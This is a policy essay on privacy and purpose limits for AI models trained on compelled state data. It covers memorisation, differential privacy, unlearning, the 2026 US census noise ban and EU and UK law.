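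The harm membership inference can do depends on the dataset. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts how well cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. Anyone who learns that a person was in its training data learns that the person has cancer. Foresight's training data covers almost everyone in England, so membership reveals hardly anything.

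A model can memorise personal details even when it is trained to give only short, impersonal answers. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) covers tasks such as classification, in which personal details appear in the text the model reads but never in the answer it should give. Models still memorised those details. A tax office that fine-tuned a model to sort letters by subject could therefore end up with taxpayers' names in the model's weights.

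### What a model learns about groups

If a patient's Type 1 objection kept her record out of the national dataset, nobody can extract it from Foresight. But her objection has almost no effect on what others can predict about her. Foresight has learned from millions of people like her, so if a doctor entered her history, the model could still estimate her risk of a heart attack.

This kind of inference can be hard to tell from memory. When Tonekaboni and colleagues gave their model a record with a very low count of one type of immune cell, it predicted HIV in more than 30 per cent of its continuations. A competent doctor might also have suspected HIV. The researchers were more worried about a 48-year-old who had come to hospital with a history of falls, because the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31 per cent of continuations. To distinguish inference from memory, they changed a personal detail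 such as the patient's age and ran the model again. A prediction that survives small changes like this probably rests on a general pattern, while one that disappears may come from one person's memorised record.

People train medical models to learn group patterns, so no sensible privacy method tries to remove those patterns. They can still hurt people, as the wartime census tables did when soldiers used them to choose which blocks to search. A model trained on benefit records might learn which claimants tend to drop out of contact with officials. An immigration agency could use that pattern on people who have never claimed benefits, and deleting any one claimant's file would not noticeably change the pattern.

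### Differential privacy and its arithmetic

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a published result or a model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. Training involves some randomness, so each dataset could produce many different models. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

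Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and smaller is stronger. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure, which the following arithmetic ignores.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a certain man's record was in the data. Those are odds of 1 to 99. Studying the model can multiply the odds by e^ε at most, so an attacker who starts with a belief p can end with no more than

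p × e^ε ÷ (p × e^ε + 1 − p)

| ε | Odds multiply by at most | A 1% belief can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 4 | 55 | 36% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% |

A developer can truthfully describe a model as differentially private with ε at 1, where an attacker learns little, or with ε at 8, where an attacker could become nearly certain without the guarantee being broken.

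These figures are upper bounds, and real attacks often achieve far less. In *LLM-CEG* (2026), a membership attack scored 0.88 on the usual scale against a model trained without the protection. Versions trained with ε at 8 and 0.5 resisted the attack equally well, so a custodian with a loose guarantee may be safe in practice. But the test covers only one attack, and a guarantee is valuable mainly because it also holds against attacks nobody has invented yet.

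To train a model this way, the program limits how much any single example can change the weights at each update step. It adds up these limited changes across a large batch, then adds random noise before updating the weights. The noise has to be large enough to hide whether any one example was included.

*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that nothing done to the model later can weaken the privacy guarantee, unless someone goes back to the original data. A police force that obtained a copy ten years later would face the same limit on what it could learn from the model about any one person, even if ministers had broken their promises by then. It could still use the patterns the model had learned about groups. Privacy losses add up when a custodian uses the same records again, so two models that each have an ε of 1 can together have an ε of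 2.

### One person with hundreds of records

The definition protects each record separately, but a person may have many records. If each record has a guarantee of ε, someone with k records has a guarantee of only k × ε. With ε at 1, a patient with five notes has a combined ε of 5, and the attacker's 1 per cent belief can rise to 60 per cent. The patients in the study by Ronaghi and colleagues had an average of 14 notes each, which would allow that belief to rise above 99.9 per cent.

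Foresight's records contain about 175 events per patient. Setting ε at 1 for each event would give the average patient almost no protection. To give that patient an overall ε of 1, the custodian would have to set it at about 0.006 per event. The guarantee would be weakest for the people with the longest histories, who tend to be the sickest.

The remedy is to treat everything about one person as a single unit, so that the noise hides that person's whole history. This would suit Foresight, which already turns each patient's records into one sequence. It is harder with letters or doctors' notes, because a mother's file may also describe her son's illness.

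A published model's differential privacy guarantee may not cover a whole document or person. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with one billion weights that Google trained entirely with differential privacy. Its privacy-loss bound, ε, is 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document fills several sequences, and the training mix could include up to seven copies of the same document, each counted separately. A short document that appeared seven times would have a combined ε of 14. That may be acceptable for web pages, but for medical files an ε is close to meaningless until the custodian says whether it covers one note or all of a patient's records.

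### The cost in accuracy

VaultGemma was trained with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can memorise from any one piece of training text. To test for memorisation, its developers took about a million samples of the training text, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it could continue with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model showed some.

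But VaultGemma correctly answered only 11 per cent of the questions on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, while Gemma 3, a non-private Google model of the same size, answered 40 per cent. On easy science questions, VaultGemma scored 52 per cent and Gemma 3 scored 71. VaultGemma's developers say it is roughly as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap probably comes from Gemma 3's newer training methods, since VaultGemma used those of Gemma 2.

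Fine-tuning with differential privacy has smaller drawbacks, but it can make a model state falsehoods as well as learn less. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a six-billion-weight model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and checked the claims in the articles it then wrote. On AI topics that were new to the model, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 33 to 38 per cent. With differential privacy, the share was 34 per cent at ε = 16 and 32 per cent at ε = 8, so the stricter setting wiped out the benefit of the new data. The privately trained models made false statements in place of what they had failed to learn, rather than simply leaving it out.

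They also found that a fact had to recur several times before a privately trained model learned it. This creates a conflict for health data. One reason for training Foresight on national records was to help patients with rare diseases, but a private model learns least about these patients, so the method that protects them also makes the model less useful to them.

Large datasets ease the conflict. The noise only has to hide one person's contribution, so it matters less when the program averages over more people. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how developers can trade computing power, privacy and accuracy against one another. VaultGemma's batches held about 518,000 sequences each. A health service with 57 million patients could use batches of that size, but a single hospital couldn't. Custodians of national records therefore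 have less excuse than most for rejecting the method as impractical, although they would need much more computing power.

*LLM-CEG* is among the papers whose results suggest that privacy protections don't reduce a model's performance, but its standard of comparison was weak. Its private models did better on general text than an ordinary model that had nearly memorised its training data.

### Removing data after training

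Differential privacy has to be in place before training starts. Custodians who learn of a problem afterwards, as NHS England did with Foresight, would need a way to remove data from a trained model.

The reliable way to remove a record from a model is to retrain from the start without it. Nothing of the record can remain in the new weights, provided no copy stayed in the dataset. Foresight took only four days to train, so its custodian could retrain it every few months without the data of anyone who had since objected. If an agency has fine-tuned a general-purpose model, it can keep the original and repeat only the fine-tuning. Retraining becomes impractical when a developer has mixed the records into the original training of a very large model. Even VaultGemma, which is small by current standards, needed 2,048 specialised chips.

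Machine unlearning is a set of methods for avoiding that expense. In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the data into slices, training a separate model on each, and combining their predictions. To remove a person, the developer retrains only the model whose slice contained that person's record. The removal is exact, but each model learns from less data, and the developer has to adopt the method before training.

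Most methods for removing data from language models are approximate and work on the finished weights. A common one adjusts the weights to increase the model's error on the unwanted records, while continuing normal training on other data so that the model keeps its abilities. This takes a tiny fraction of the computing power of retraining, but nobody can tell by inspecting the weights afterwards whether the information is gone.

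Researchers judge whether removal worked by comparing the resulting model with one that never saw the data. They try to extract the removed text, ask the model questions about its content and run membership tests. A model can fail a membership test because the removal went too far. If it is unusually bad at predicting one patient's record, an attacker can infer that someone asked for that record to be removed.

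Recent evaluations have been discouraging. *MUSE*, which Weijia Shi and colleagues published in 2024, tested eight methods for removing books and news articles from models with seven billion weights. Most reduced verbatim copying, but only one avoided serious leakage on the membership test. Many also damaged the model's general abilities, and the methods worked poorly when removal requests came one after another, as they would at a public body.

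Other researchers have recovered supposedly deleted material. In a 2025 ICLR paper, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues compressed models by rounding their weights to four bits, which users often do to save memory. Unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness had left an average of 21 per cent of the unwanted knowledge in place before compression, but 83 per cent was present afterwards. The unlearning had shifted the weights so little that rounding undid most of the change. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger reported in 2024 that retraining a model on some of the facts it had supposedly lost could recover 88 per cent of its original accuracy on the others.

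These experiments suggest that approximate unlearning often hides information without removing it, although they used books, news and general facts, and results for medical codes could differ. Hiding the information could be enough while the model stays in a secure data environment where the custodian controls every query, but not once somebody else has the weights and can compress or retrain them.

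Deleting the original data can make it harder to remove its influence from a trained model. A custodian needs the remaining records to retrain the model, and usually needs the disputed records to test whether unlearning has worked. Once South Korea's ministry had destroyed its face images, nobody could use them to check the companies' algorithms. Europol's duty to delete personal data at the end of a research project creates the same difficulty. If the whole dataset was unlawful, no lawful data remains for retraining, and the only complete remedy is to delete the model, as American authorities have sometimes required.

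Even perfect retraining barely changes the group patterns a model learns. If a million people's records were removed from Foresight's training data, a new model trained on the remaining 56 million would learn almost the same medical patterns, and it could make much the same predictions about the million people removed.

### When a department withdraws the protection

A custodian that trains one model with differential privacy can train the next one on the same records without it. Something similar happened to the US census in 2026.

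From 1990 to 2010 the Census Bureau protected its tables mainly by swapping details between similar households. Its own tests then showed that outsiders could re-identify more than 52 million people from the 2010 census by linking records to commercial data, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). For the 2020 census the bureau adopted differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise to the counts. It did not add noise to the state population totals used to allocate seats in Congress.

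On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department, the bureau's parent, banned the practice. *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) declares "any use of noise infusion" inconsistent with the department's policies. The bureau must now protect people mainly by coarsening, or publishing less detail, for example by rounding figures or grouping ages. As a last resort it may withhold figures. Swapping is also barred, because the bureau treats it as a kind of noise.

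The department's main reason is accuracy. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) refers to concerns that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. At a conference in August, officials added that users can see when a figure has been rounded or withheld, but can't see what noise has done to it. Hart (2026), who heads the non-profit Data Foundation, makes a better argument in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*. Hart points out that the bureau's staff had long presented the choice of ε as a technical matter, when it is really a decision about how much risk to accept. An accountable official has a fair claim to make that decision, but the order removes the method rather than choosing a different ε.

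Critics reply that the trade-off between privacy and detail remains, and the bureau now has fewer ways to manage it. Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, argues that the bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the figures more useful than the other options that stopped the attack. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, expect less detailed data, especially for small groups and thinly populated areas. APDU, a data users' association, makes a similar point in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) and adds that older methods such as rounding are often less accurate than noise. The order leaves the bureau's legal duty of confidentiality in place, so the most likely result is coarser tables, with some added risk if officials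 misjudge how coarse they need to be.

Soon afterwards, in August, the bureau postponed the annual results of the American Community Survey, its large yearly household survey, without giving a new date. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, protested to the commerce secretary, and the Census Bureau (2026) later scheduled the release for 29 October. Accounts of the longer-term data losses conflict. Hart reports that the bureau's leaders said they were not discontinuing any products. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), which relies on notes taken by people at the same session, reports that the leaders confirmed the loss of entire datasets. It also quotes critics who see a political motive, which the officials denied. Both accounts could be true if the bureau keeps a product but publishes fewer tables in it.

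The ban doesn't apply to tables the bureau has already published, so the noise in the 2020 census stays. For new tables, an order from one department ended a protection the bureau had adopted after years of testing. Congress didn't vote on the order, and the confidentiality law didn't prevent it, because that law requires the bureau to keep answers secret but doesn't specify how.

The bureau is still adding noise to one set of statistics, its figures on jobs and employers. These draw on unemployment insurance records that states supply voluntarily, and about a dozen states required noise in their agreements. The bureau willjkeep adding it until the states agree to a change.

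## Whether a purpose limit can bind a trained model

No technical protection removes the group patterns a model learns, so whether anyone may use them for a new purpose is a legal question.

In the earlier example, a tax office trained a helpline model on taxpayers' letters, and the police want a copy of the model to search seized messages. The law let the office use the letters only for tax administration, but the police won't open any of the letters. Does the limit on the letters also restrict what the police may do with the model?

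Existing law covers part of this. The seized messages are personal data, so the police need a legal ground to run any software on them. A regulator could act against the office if it had trained the model unlawfully. The difficult case is when the office has trained a model lawfully for one job and somebody wants to use it for another.

Some lawyers think that rules written for records don't fit models. European regulators think that the existing rules apply to a model if it contains personal data. Two researchers in Germany want a new rule that would bind a model whether or not it contains personal data.

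### Rules for files applied to weights

American intelligence law has produced a detailed version of the argument that a model is not a record. Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, lets intelligence agencies collect, keep and share information about Americans only under procedures the attorney general has approved. In November 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, issued interim guidance on how those procedures apply to general-purpose models.

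Under the guidance, an agency that buys a commercial model has not "collected" the training data if it can't access the data in their original form, directly or by reverse-engineering the model. But an agency that trains a model further on information covered by its procedures must follow the rules on using, querying, keeping and sharing that information. Even a prompt to the finished model may count as a query of the training data.

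Feldman (2026), in *The Collection Fallacy*, argues that the rules on keeping, sharing and querying collected information stop making sense when agencies apply them to model weights. The Defense Department's procedures generally let it keep unevaluated information about Americans for no more than five years. If one document in the training data reaches its deletion date, the department may have to discard the whole model, because nobody can reliably remove that document's influence without retraining. The sharing rules could require every user to have clearance for all the training documents, even if the model never reproduces any of them. The query rules are designed for analysts looking up stored records, but a prompt makes the model generate new text.

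Feldman expects cautious agency lawyers to conclude that their agencies can't train models at all. Agencies would then buy commercial models that they can't inspect, or use retrieval without changing a model's weights. Feldman would instead exempt models that demonstrably don't memorise, have survived adversarial testing and filter personal details out of their answers, and argues that rules should depend on "what the user sees".

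The argument is persuasive about clearances but less so about deletion. An agency could repeat the fine-tuning every year without the expired documents, though this would be expensive. Feldman also accepts that models sometimes memorise training data but considers the risk manageable. This view may be too confident about fine-tuned models, given how much the model trained on doctors' notes revealed. An output filter works only while the agency controls access, since anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter.

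The argument also does little to weaken purpose limits. A deletion rule only works if there is a record to delete, but officials can follow a rule about use without one. A police force can obey an instruction to use a model only for traffic analysis without knowing anything about its weights. The guidance already applies such a rule to training by barring agencies from modifying a model with covered information without "an authorized purpose". If legislators judged models only by their outputs, as Feldman proposes, the police could use the helpline model freely, because its output would never include a letter.

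Treating the purchase of a model differently from training one creates a separate risk for compelled data. A contractor could train a model on tax letters and keep a copy of the model. Under the guidance's test, an intelligence agency that bought the copy would not count as having collected the letters unless it could extract them. Feldman would narrow the gap by relaxing the rules for agencies that train their own models. Legislators could also narrow it by requiring agencies that buy models to find out what data the seller used and why people had supplied it.

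### When a model counts as personal data

In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or that a user could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. To assess this, regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

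Five months earlier, Hamburg's regulator had argued the opposite, that a large language model stores no personal data because training breaks text into fragments and keeps only the statistical relations between them. The EDPB's position fits the evidence on memorisation better.

Under the EDPB's approach, the helpline case depends on testing what can be extracted from the model. If an attacker could recover passages of the letters, the office would be disclosing personal data by giving the police a copy of the model. It would then have to weigh the usual compatibility factors or find a law that permits the transfer. If nobody could recover anything about a taxpayer, data protection law would not apply to the model, and the limit on the letters would lapse once training was over.

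The opinion notes that the compatibility of purposes may matter for AI but expressly leaves the question aside. Under the opinion, if a developer trains a model unlawfully but the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach should not make later use unlawful. It would be strange if a purpose limit on letters that the office used lawfully restricted later use of such a model when unlawful training does not.

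Courts in copyright cases have also had to decide whether a trained model contains its training data. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it, because it did not store them. A week later a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics, which simple prompts could reproduce almost word for word. These first-instance rulings suggest that judges will want evidence about the particular model, though they don't bind data protection regulators.

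Whether a model counts as personal data may also depend on who holds it. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on comments that an EU agency had sent to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. It held that such data can be personal for the sender but not for a recipient with no reasonable way to identify anyone. If the same reasoning applies to weights, the helpline model could be personal data when held by the police, who have many ways to identify a taxpayer, but not when held by a small software firm.

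Under this approach, the better the tax office protects the letters, for example by training with strong differential privacy, the more likely the model is to be anonymous and free of any purpose limit. That is reasonable if the limit exists only to protect the people who wrote the letters, since nobody can learn about them individually. But it leaves other people unprotected when the police use the model's patterns on them. An assessment of anonymity can also go out of date. If somebody invents a better extraction attack in 2030, regulators may decide that the model was personal data after copies are already in use elsewhere.

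### Attaching the purpose to the model

In the 2024 preprint *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose a rule for models that contain no personal data. Their main example is a hospital that trains a model to detect psychiatric illness from patients' voices. The patients volunteer their recordings to improve treatment, and the model is anonymous. The hospital can then sell it to an insurance company, which could run it on people who phone to apply for a policy. Data protection law covers those calls, but an applicant who refuses consent may not get insurance.

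The patients in this example can't protect the applicants, and may never learn of the sale. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore want to regulate possession of the model as well as each use of it. They argue that a company that can infer illness from almost anybody's voice has an advantage over the public even before it scores anyone.

Their first rule would let people train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes behind the original data collection. Their second rule would require anyone who wants to train a model on a dataset, even an anonymous one, to prove why its original collector gathered it and to keep to that purpose. They call this "backward accountability" because whoever wants to use the data must trace it.

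Enforcement would start with the developer, who would check the data's history and assess how others might misuse the model. If that assessment found possible high-risk uses, the developer would have to register the model and its purpose in a public database. The developer would also need a regulator's permission to publish the weights of such a model. The regulator could instead require hosted access, in which the developer keeps the weights and lets approved users send queries. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Office, a European Commission body that helps enforce the EU's AI Act, could check later uses against the register.

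Under this proposal, the police could not have the helpline model, however well the office had protected the letters. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would also require models trained for research to stay in research. European law presumes that research is compatible with the data's original purpose, but that presumption does not include this requirement.

The proposal has gaps. The first rule permits only the original purposes, but elsewhere the paper refers to compatible ones, which would bring back the vagueness of current law. South Korea's regulator accepted passenger tracking as "immigration screening", and a register would not have stopped the tracking if the ministry had entered that phrase as the model's purpose. The developer would also do the first risk assessment, although the paper criticises the AI Act for letting providers describe the purpose of their own systems.

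Regulators might struggle to detect violations too. An insurer could build the voice model into a larger system that never displays a diagnosis, and nobody can recall published weights. Hosted access deals with this better than a register because the developer can cut off a user who breaks the rules.

A more basic objection is that some new uses are good. A health service's model for planning hospital beds might also help it prepare for an epidemic, but a strict rule would forbid this until the law changed, and people could die in the meantime. Yet a legislature can write an emergency exception in advance, as Sweden eventually did for identifying the dead, and the vote would at least make the new purpose public. Critics could also call the rule futile where an insurer can record its own customers and train a similar model. This objection is weaker for compelled data, since hardly anyone but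 the state could assemble a nation's tax or health records.

### Whether training a general-purpose model is a purpose

A purpose limit requires somebody to say what the model is for. A developer might answer that the purpose is to train a general-purpose model. That answer describes a real activity with a beginning and an end, but it gives people no idea what will happen to the trained model.

The UK regulator's 2024 consultation, the ICO's *Generative AI second call for evidence*, treats collecting data, developing a model and building an application on that model as separate purposes. A developer must explain each purpose clearly enough for the people whose data it uses to understand why it needs that data. The ICO warned that "developing a generative AI model" is so broad a purpose that developers will struggle to show why they need particular data. It kept this position in its December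 2024 response to the consultation.

The regulator accepted that early stages are harder to define and asked developers to consider what a model will be able to do and what kinds of application could result. This is a sensible compromise for a company building a commercial product, but a developer could satisfy it by listing many possible uses. A stricter test for compelled data would be whether the stated purpose rules anything out. "Answering taxpayers' questions about tax" excludes a search tool for detectives, while "developing a general-purpose model" excludes almost nothing.

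Treating each stage separately helps more before training than after it. A tax office that wanted to train a second model on the letters would have to ask whether that was compatible with why it held them. If it reused the first model instead, and the weights contained no personal data, that reuse would involve no personal data from the letters to assess. The regulator's approach therefore doesn't close the gap that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier identified.

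Biega and Finck are more optimistic. They argue that purpose limitation still works in data-driven systems and may even make models more robust by keeping irrelevant data out. They cite a set of simulations in which researchers shuffled search queries and product ratings between users' profiles and could still personalise results well. But Biega and Finck studied systems for recommending, profiling and making decisions, whose tasks developers know in advance. Their evidence is of little use for judging a model whose buyers will choose its tasks later. They also list the cost of removing personal data from a trained model as an obstacle, so they don't assume a custodian can easily correct a mistake after training.

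Even so, their argument suits public bodies quite well. A tax office that wants a helpline already knows the task. It can take a general-purpose model that somebody else trained on other data, fine-tune it on a limited set of letters and state a meaningful purpose. Stating one is much harder if the state supplies its records to train a general-purpose model from the start, because neither the state nor the developer can then say what the model will be used for. A legislature could still authorise that training, but it would be giving up the purpose limit and should say so.

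### What the EU's AI Act permits

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates systems mainly by the risk of their uses. It requires developers of high-risk systems to track where their training data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected, but it does not require the system's purpose to match the original one. A company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on a developer's duties, such as managing risks and keeping technical records. The Act counts health and life insurance pricing as high-risk, so the insurer in the example would have to meet those duties but could still use the hospital's model.

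Article 10 of the Act, as passed in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They may not share the sensitive data with others, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. This purpose limit applies to the data but not to the corrected model.

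The Commission later proposed to let more developers use sensitive data in this way. The EU's data protection authorities asked legislators to keep the strict necessity test, according to Mondaq's *EDPB EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation*. Parliament approved amendments to the AI Act in June 2026 (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)), and they took effect in July.

Article 59 goes further and lets developers train a system on personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. The system must serve a substantial public interest, and the training must take place in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled programme in which developers test systems under a regulator's supervision. The permitted areas include public health, energy, transport safety and the quality of public services, so a tax helpline could qualify.

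The conditions are fairly strict. The developer must need the data to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and must show that anonymous or artificial data would not be enough. It must keep the data in an isolated environment, publish a summary of the project and delete the data at the end. The work may not lead to decisions affecting the people in the records. For law enforcement projects, a specific national or EU law must also authorise the processing.

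Article 59 doesn't override laws that reserve data for stated purposes. Germany's toll law has an exclusive-use clause, so its toll records should stay out of a sandbox, but most state records have no such clause. The duty to delete applies to the data, as it does in Europol's research projects, and Article 59 does not limit the trained system to the public interest that justified the training.

### The Digital Omnibus

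In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify several digital laws, including the GDPR. One change would confirm that developers may rely on their "legitimate interests" to process personal data for AI. This existing legal ground requires no consent, but developers must weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. Another change would have narrowed the definition of personal data.

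The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged legislators to reject the second proposal because it would weaken the protection of individuals (EDPB and EDPS (2026)). National governments also resisted it, keeping the existing definition in the negotiating position they agreed in the Council on 21 October 2026.

Governments changed their minds about AI training. In April they opposed the new article on legitimate interests, and Agence Europe reported this under the title *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Six months later they included a version of it, Article 88bis, in their position. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the whole text, but Germany's reported objections concerned matters such as cookies and the lack of an impact assessment.

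Critics and supporters disagree about how much Article 88bis would change. noyb's *AI* (2026) says that companies' interests would automatically prevail and calls the change "digital expropriation". Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that the balancing test would remain, along with a right to object, and that many developers already rely on legitimate interests. If Cornelißen is right, the article changes less than noyb fears. Still, ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that the right to object would be worth little to someone whose data a developer had already used.

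The change would have little direct effect on state custodians, because the GDPR does not let public authorities rely on legitimate interests when performing their tasks. A tax office would still need a basis in law to train its helpline. The change matters more for companies that obtain compelled data, such as a supplier of school software that holds pupils' work. Education unions raised this concern in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026). A legal ground for training doesn't by itself make the training compatible with the reason for collecting the data, so the supplier should still have to address compatibility.

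The Council's new Article 25a could have a larger effect on state records. According to Cornelißen, data with names replaced by codes would not count as personal for a recipient that can't identify the people behind them. If a health service sent coded medical histories to an AI company that had no way to identify the patients, the GDPR's purpose limit would not bind the company. The health service would still have to justify sending the records. The GDPR would also still cover contractors that process data on the health service's behalf, and anyone who later received the data and could identify patients. Much would depend on whether regulators treated long medical histories as identifiable, since the dates in them often make patients recognisable.

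One draft of the Omnibus came close to putting a purpose limit on a model. The Omnibus would tolerate sensitive data that developers collect by accident, but they must delete the data when they find them. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a May draft that covered cases where deletion would mean rebuilding the model. The developer would have to protect the remaining data against "any processing for other purposes". Cornelißen's account of the October text mentions only a duty to keep such data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. Either version would cover only data collected by accident, so neither could justify a model like Foresight, whose developers used health records deliberately.

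None of these changes to the GDPR is law yet. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, and Rudl reports that Parliament should settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council can begin only after that.

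## The argument from past function creep to stricter rules for training

No European law yet ties an anonymous model to the purpose for which a state collected its training data. Much therefore depends on whether a custodian should allow the training in the first place. Critics often appeal to history here, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People give the state compelled data in return for a promise about its use.
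2. Such promises often give way when a powerful institution wants the data.
3. A trained model is harder to recall or confine than a database.
4. The more capable and general a model is, the more uses people can find for it.

Therefore, permission to train should not rest on a promise about later use.

Stricter rules are more modest than a ban, since they would still allow training where something firmer than a promise limits the harm. The argument for them also assumes, without saying so, that some later uses would be bad. Some past uses plainly were, but Sweden also used newborn blood samples for a new purpose when it identified tsunami victims, and few people would call that a harm.

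### What the promise is for

The state's promise to use tax returns only for collecting tax is better understood as part of its justification for compelling people to file them than as its side of a bargain, because taxpayers have to file whether or not the state promises anything. A parliament that makes everyone report their income to collect tax has defended using its power for that purpose. If officials want to use the returns for something else, somebody has to defend that use too.

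A democratic legislature can change how the state uses people's data, even if they were given an earlier assurance. Parliaments change pensions and tax rules that people have planned their lives around, and it would be strange if an assurance on an old form bound them for ever. People also benefit from public services that depend on shared data. *Uniting the UK's Health Data* (Sudlow, 2024), a review for England's chief medical officer and other senior officials, reports that 15 to 20 years of surveys and focus groups consistently found overwhelming support for using health data to benefit patients and the public. But many people were more cautious about uses from which organisations might profit, and most wanted to be able to refuse some uses beyond their own care. This evidence therefore shows weaker support for training a company's AI model than for a cancer study.

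The appeal to democracy works only if the legislature considers the new use. Britain's Health Bill may not meet this condition. Katie Bramall, who chairs the British Medical Association's GP committee for England, said in May that the committee had taken no part in discussions about who would have access to the planned single patient record, or for what purposes (BMA (2026), *BMA responds to media reports on the Single Patient Record*). Booth and Smith expect the access rules to be "whatever the Secretary of State wants". Parliament could still write the purposes into the bill. If it leaves them to a minister, MPs will not have voted on any particular use.

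A custodian can lose data even when it breaks a promise lawfully. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that people reasonably expect limits on reuse even where the data are anonymous and the law allows it, and that fewer will volunteer for research if institutions disappoint them. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a letter in which the minister, James Frith, blamed this mistrust for a rise of roughly 60,000 opt-outs in four months. That is about one patient in a thousand, so the loss so far is small, but it would matter if the rise continued.

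### How often promises fail

Nobody knows how often promises about compelled data fail, because most refusals to allow new uses of the data stay private. The known cases show that promises sometimes fail even when officials made them sincerely, and that whoever makes one usually can't bind a successor. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) makes the related argument that the reforms that make AI usable in public administration can become a vulnerability after a change of government.

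Even a low failure rate could matter, because a state may hold compelled data for decades. The following illustration uses invented rates. Suppose the chance that somebody repurposes a dataset or model is p in every year in which nobody has yet done so. Then:

chance of repurposing within n years = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the promise has a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, the chance that it fails at some point in 30 years is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent.

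| Yearly chance (invented) | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 14% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% |

The real risk varies from year to year, because demands for data cluster around wars, attacks and changes of government. The rate is also uncertain, and if the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3.5 per cent, it still averages 2 per cent but the 30-year figure falls to about 40 per cent. These figures are for any new use, harmful or not. If only one new use in four were harmful, the 0.5 per cent row would give the chance of harm.

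One long success is weak evidence that a limit will last. Germany's ban on police use of toll data has lasted 22 years, but by the same arithmetic, a ban with a 2 per cent risk of failing each year would have a 64 per cent chance of lasting that long.

A model may not stay useful for 30 years, because medical practice changes. A model trained on records from 2018 to 2023 will probably forecast less accurately by 2035. A custodian that deletes the weights after five years faces only the five-year risk, but one that trains a replacement every few years under the same promise faces the risk for as long as the programme runs.

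### Whether a model is harder to control than a database

A copied table of addresses is as impossible to recall as a model's weights. A custodian can confine a model by keeping it in the same place as the records. Sudlow compares a secure data environment to a reading library, because analysts can't take individual records away. King's College London (2025) stressed in its announcement of Foresight that both the model and the patient data stayed "under strict NHS control", and this control later made the pause effective.

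However, mistakes are harder to correct in a model than in a table. A custodian can delete one patient's row from a table but can't reliably remove her influence from a model's weights without retraining. Misuse is also harder to detect. An inspector who finds a table of names and diagnoses on an insurer's server knows something is wrong, whereas a model inside a larger pricing system may look like any other component. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier add that a company that has merged with or bought the original developer may reuse the model years later.

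Confinement also limits a model's uses. medConfidential wants developers to do safety testing inside the secure environment and take out only the new knowledge, for example that a drug works better for certain patients. Other doctors can check and challenge such a finding. This arrangement suits a research project, but a model that forecasts one patient's risk is useful only if her doctor can run it. The custodian must then distribute copies or let hospitals send queries, and either way many more people gain access to the model.

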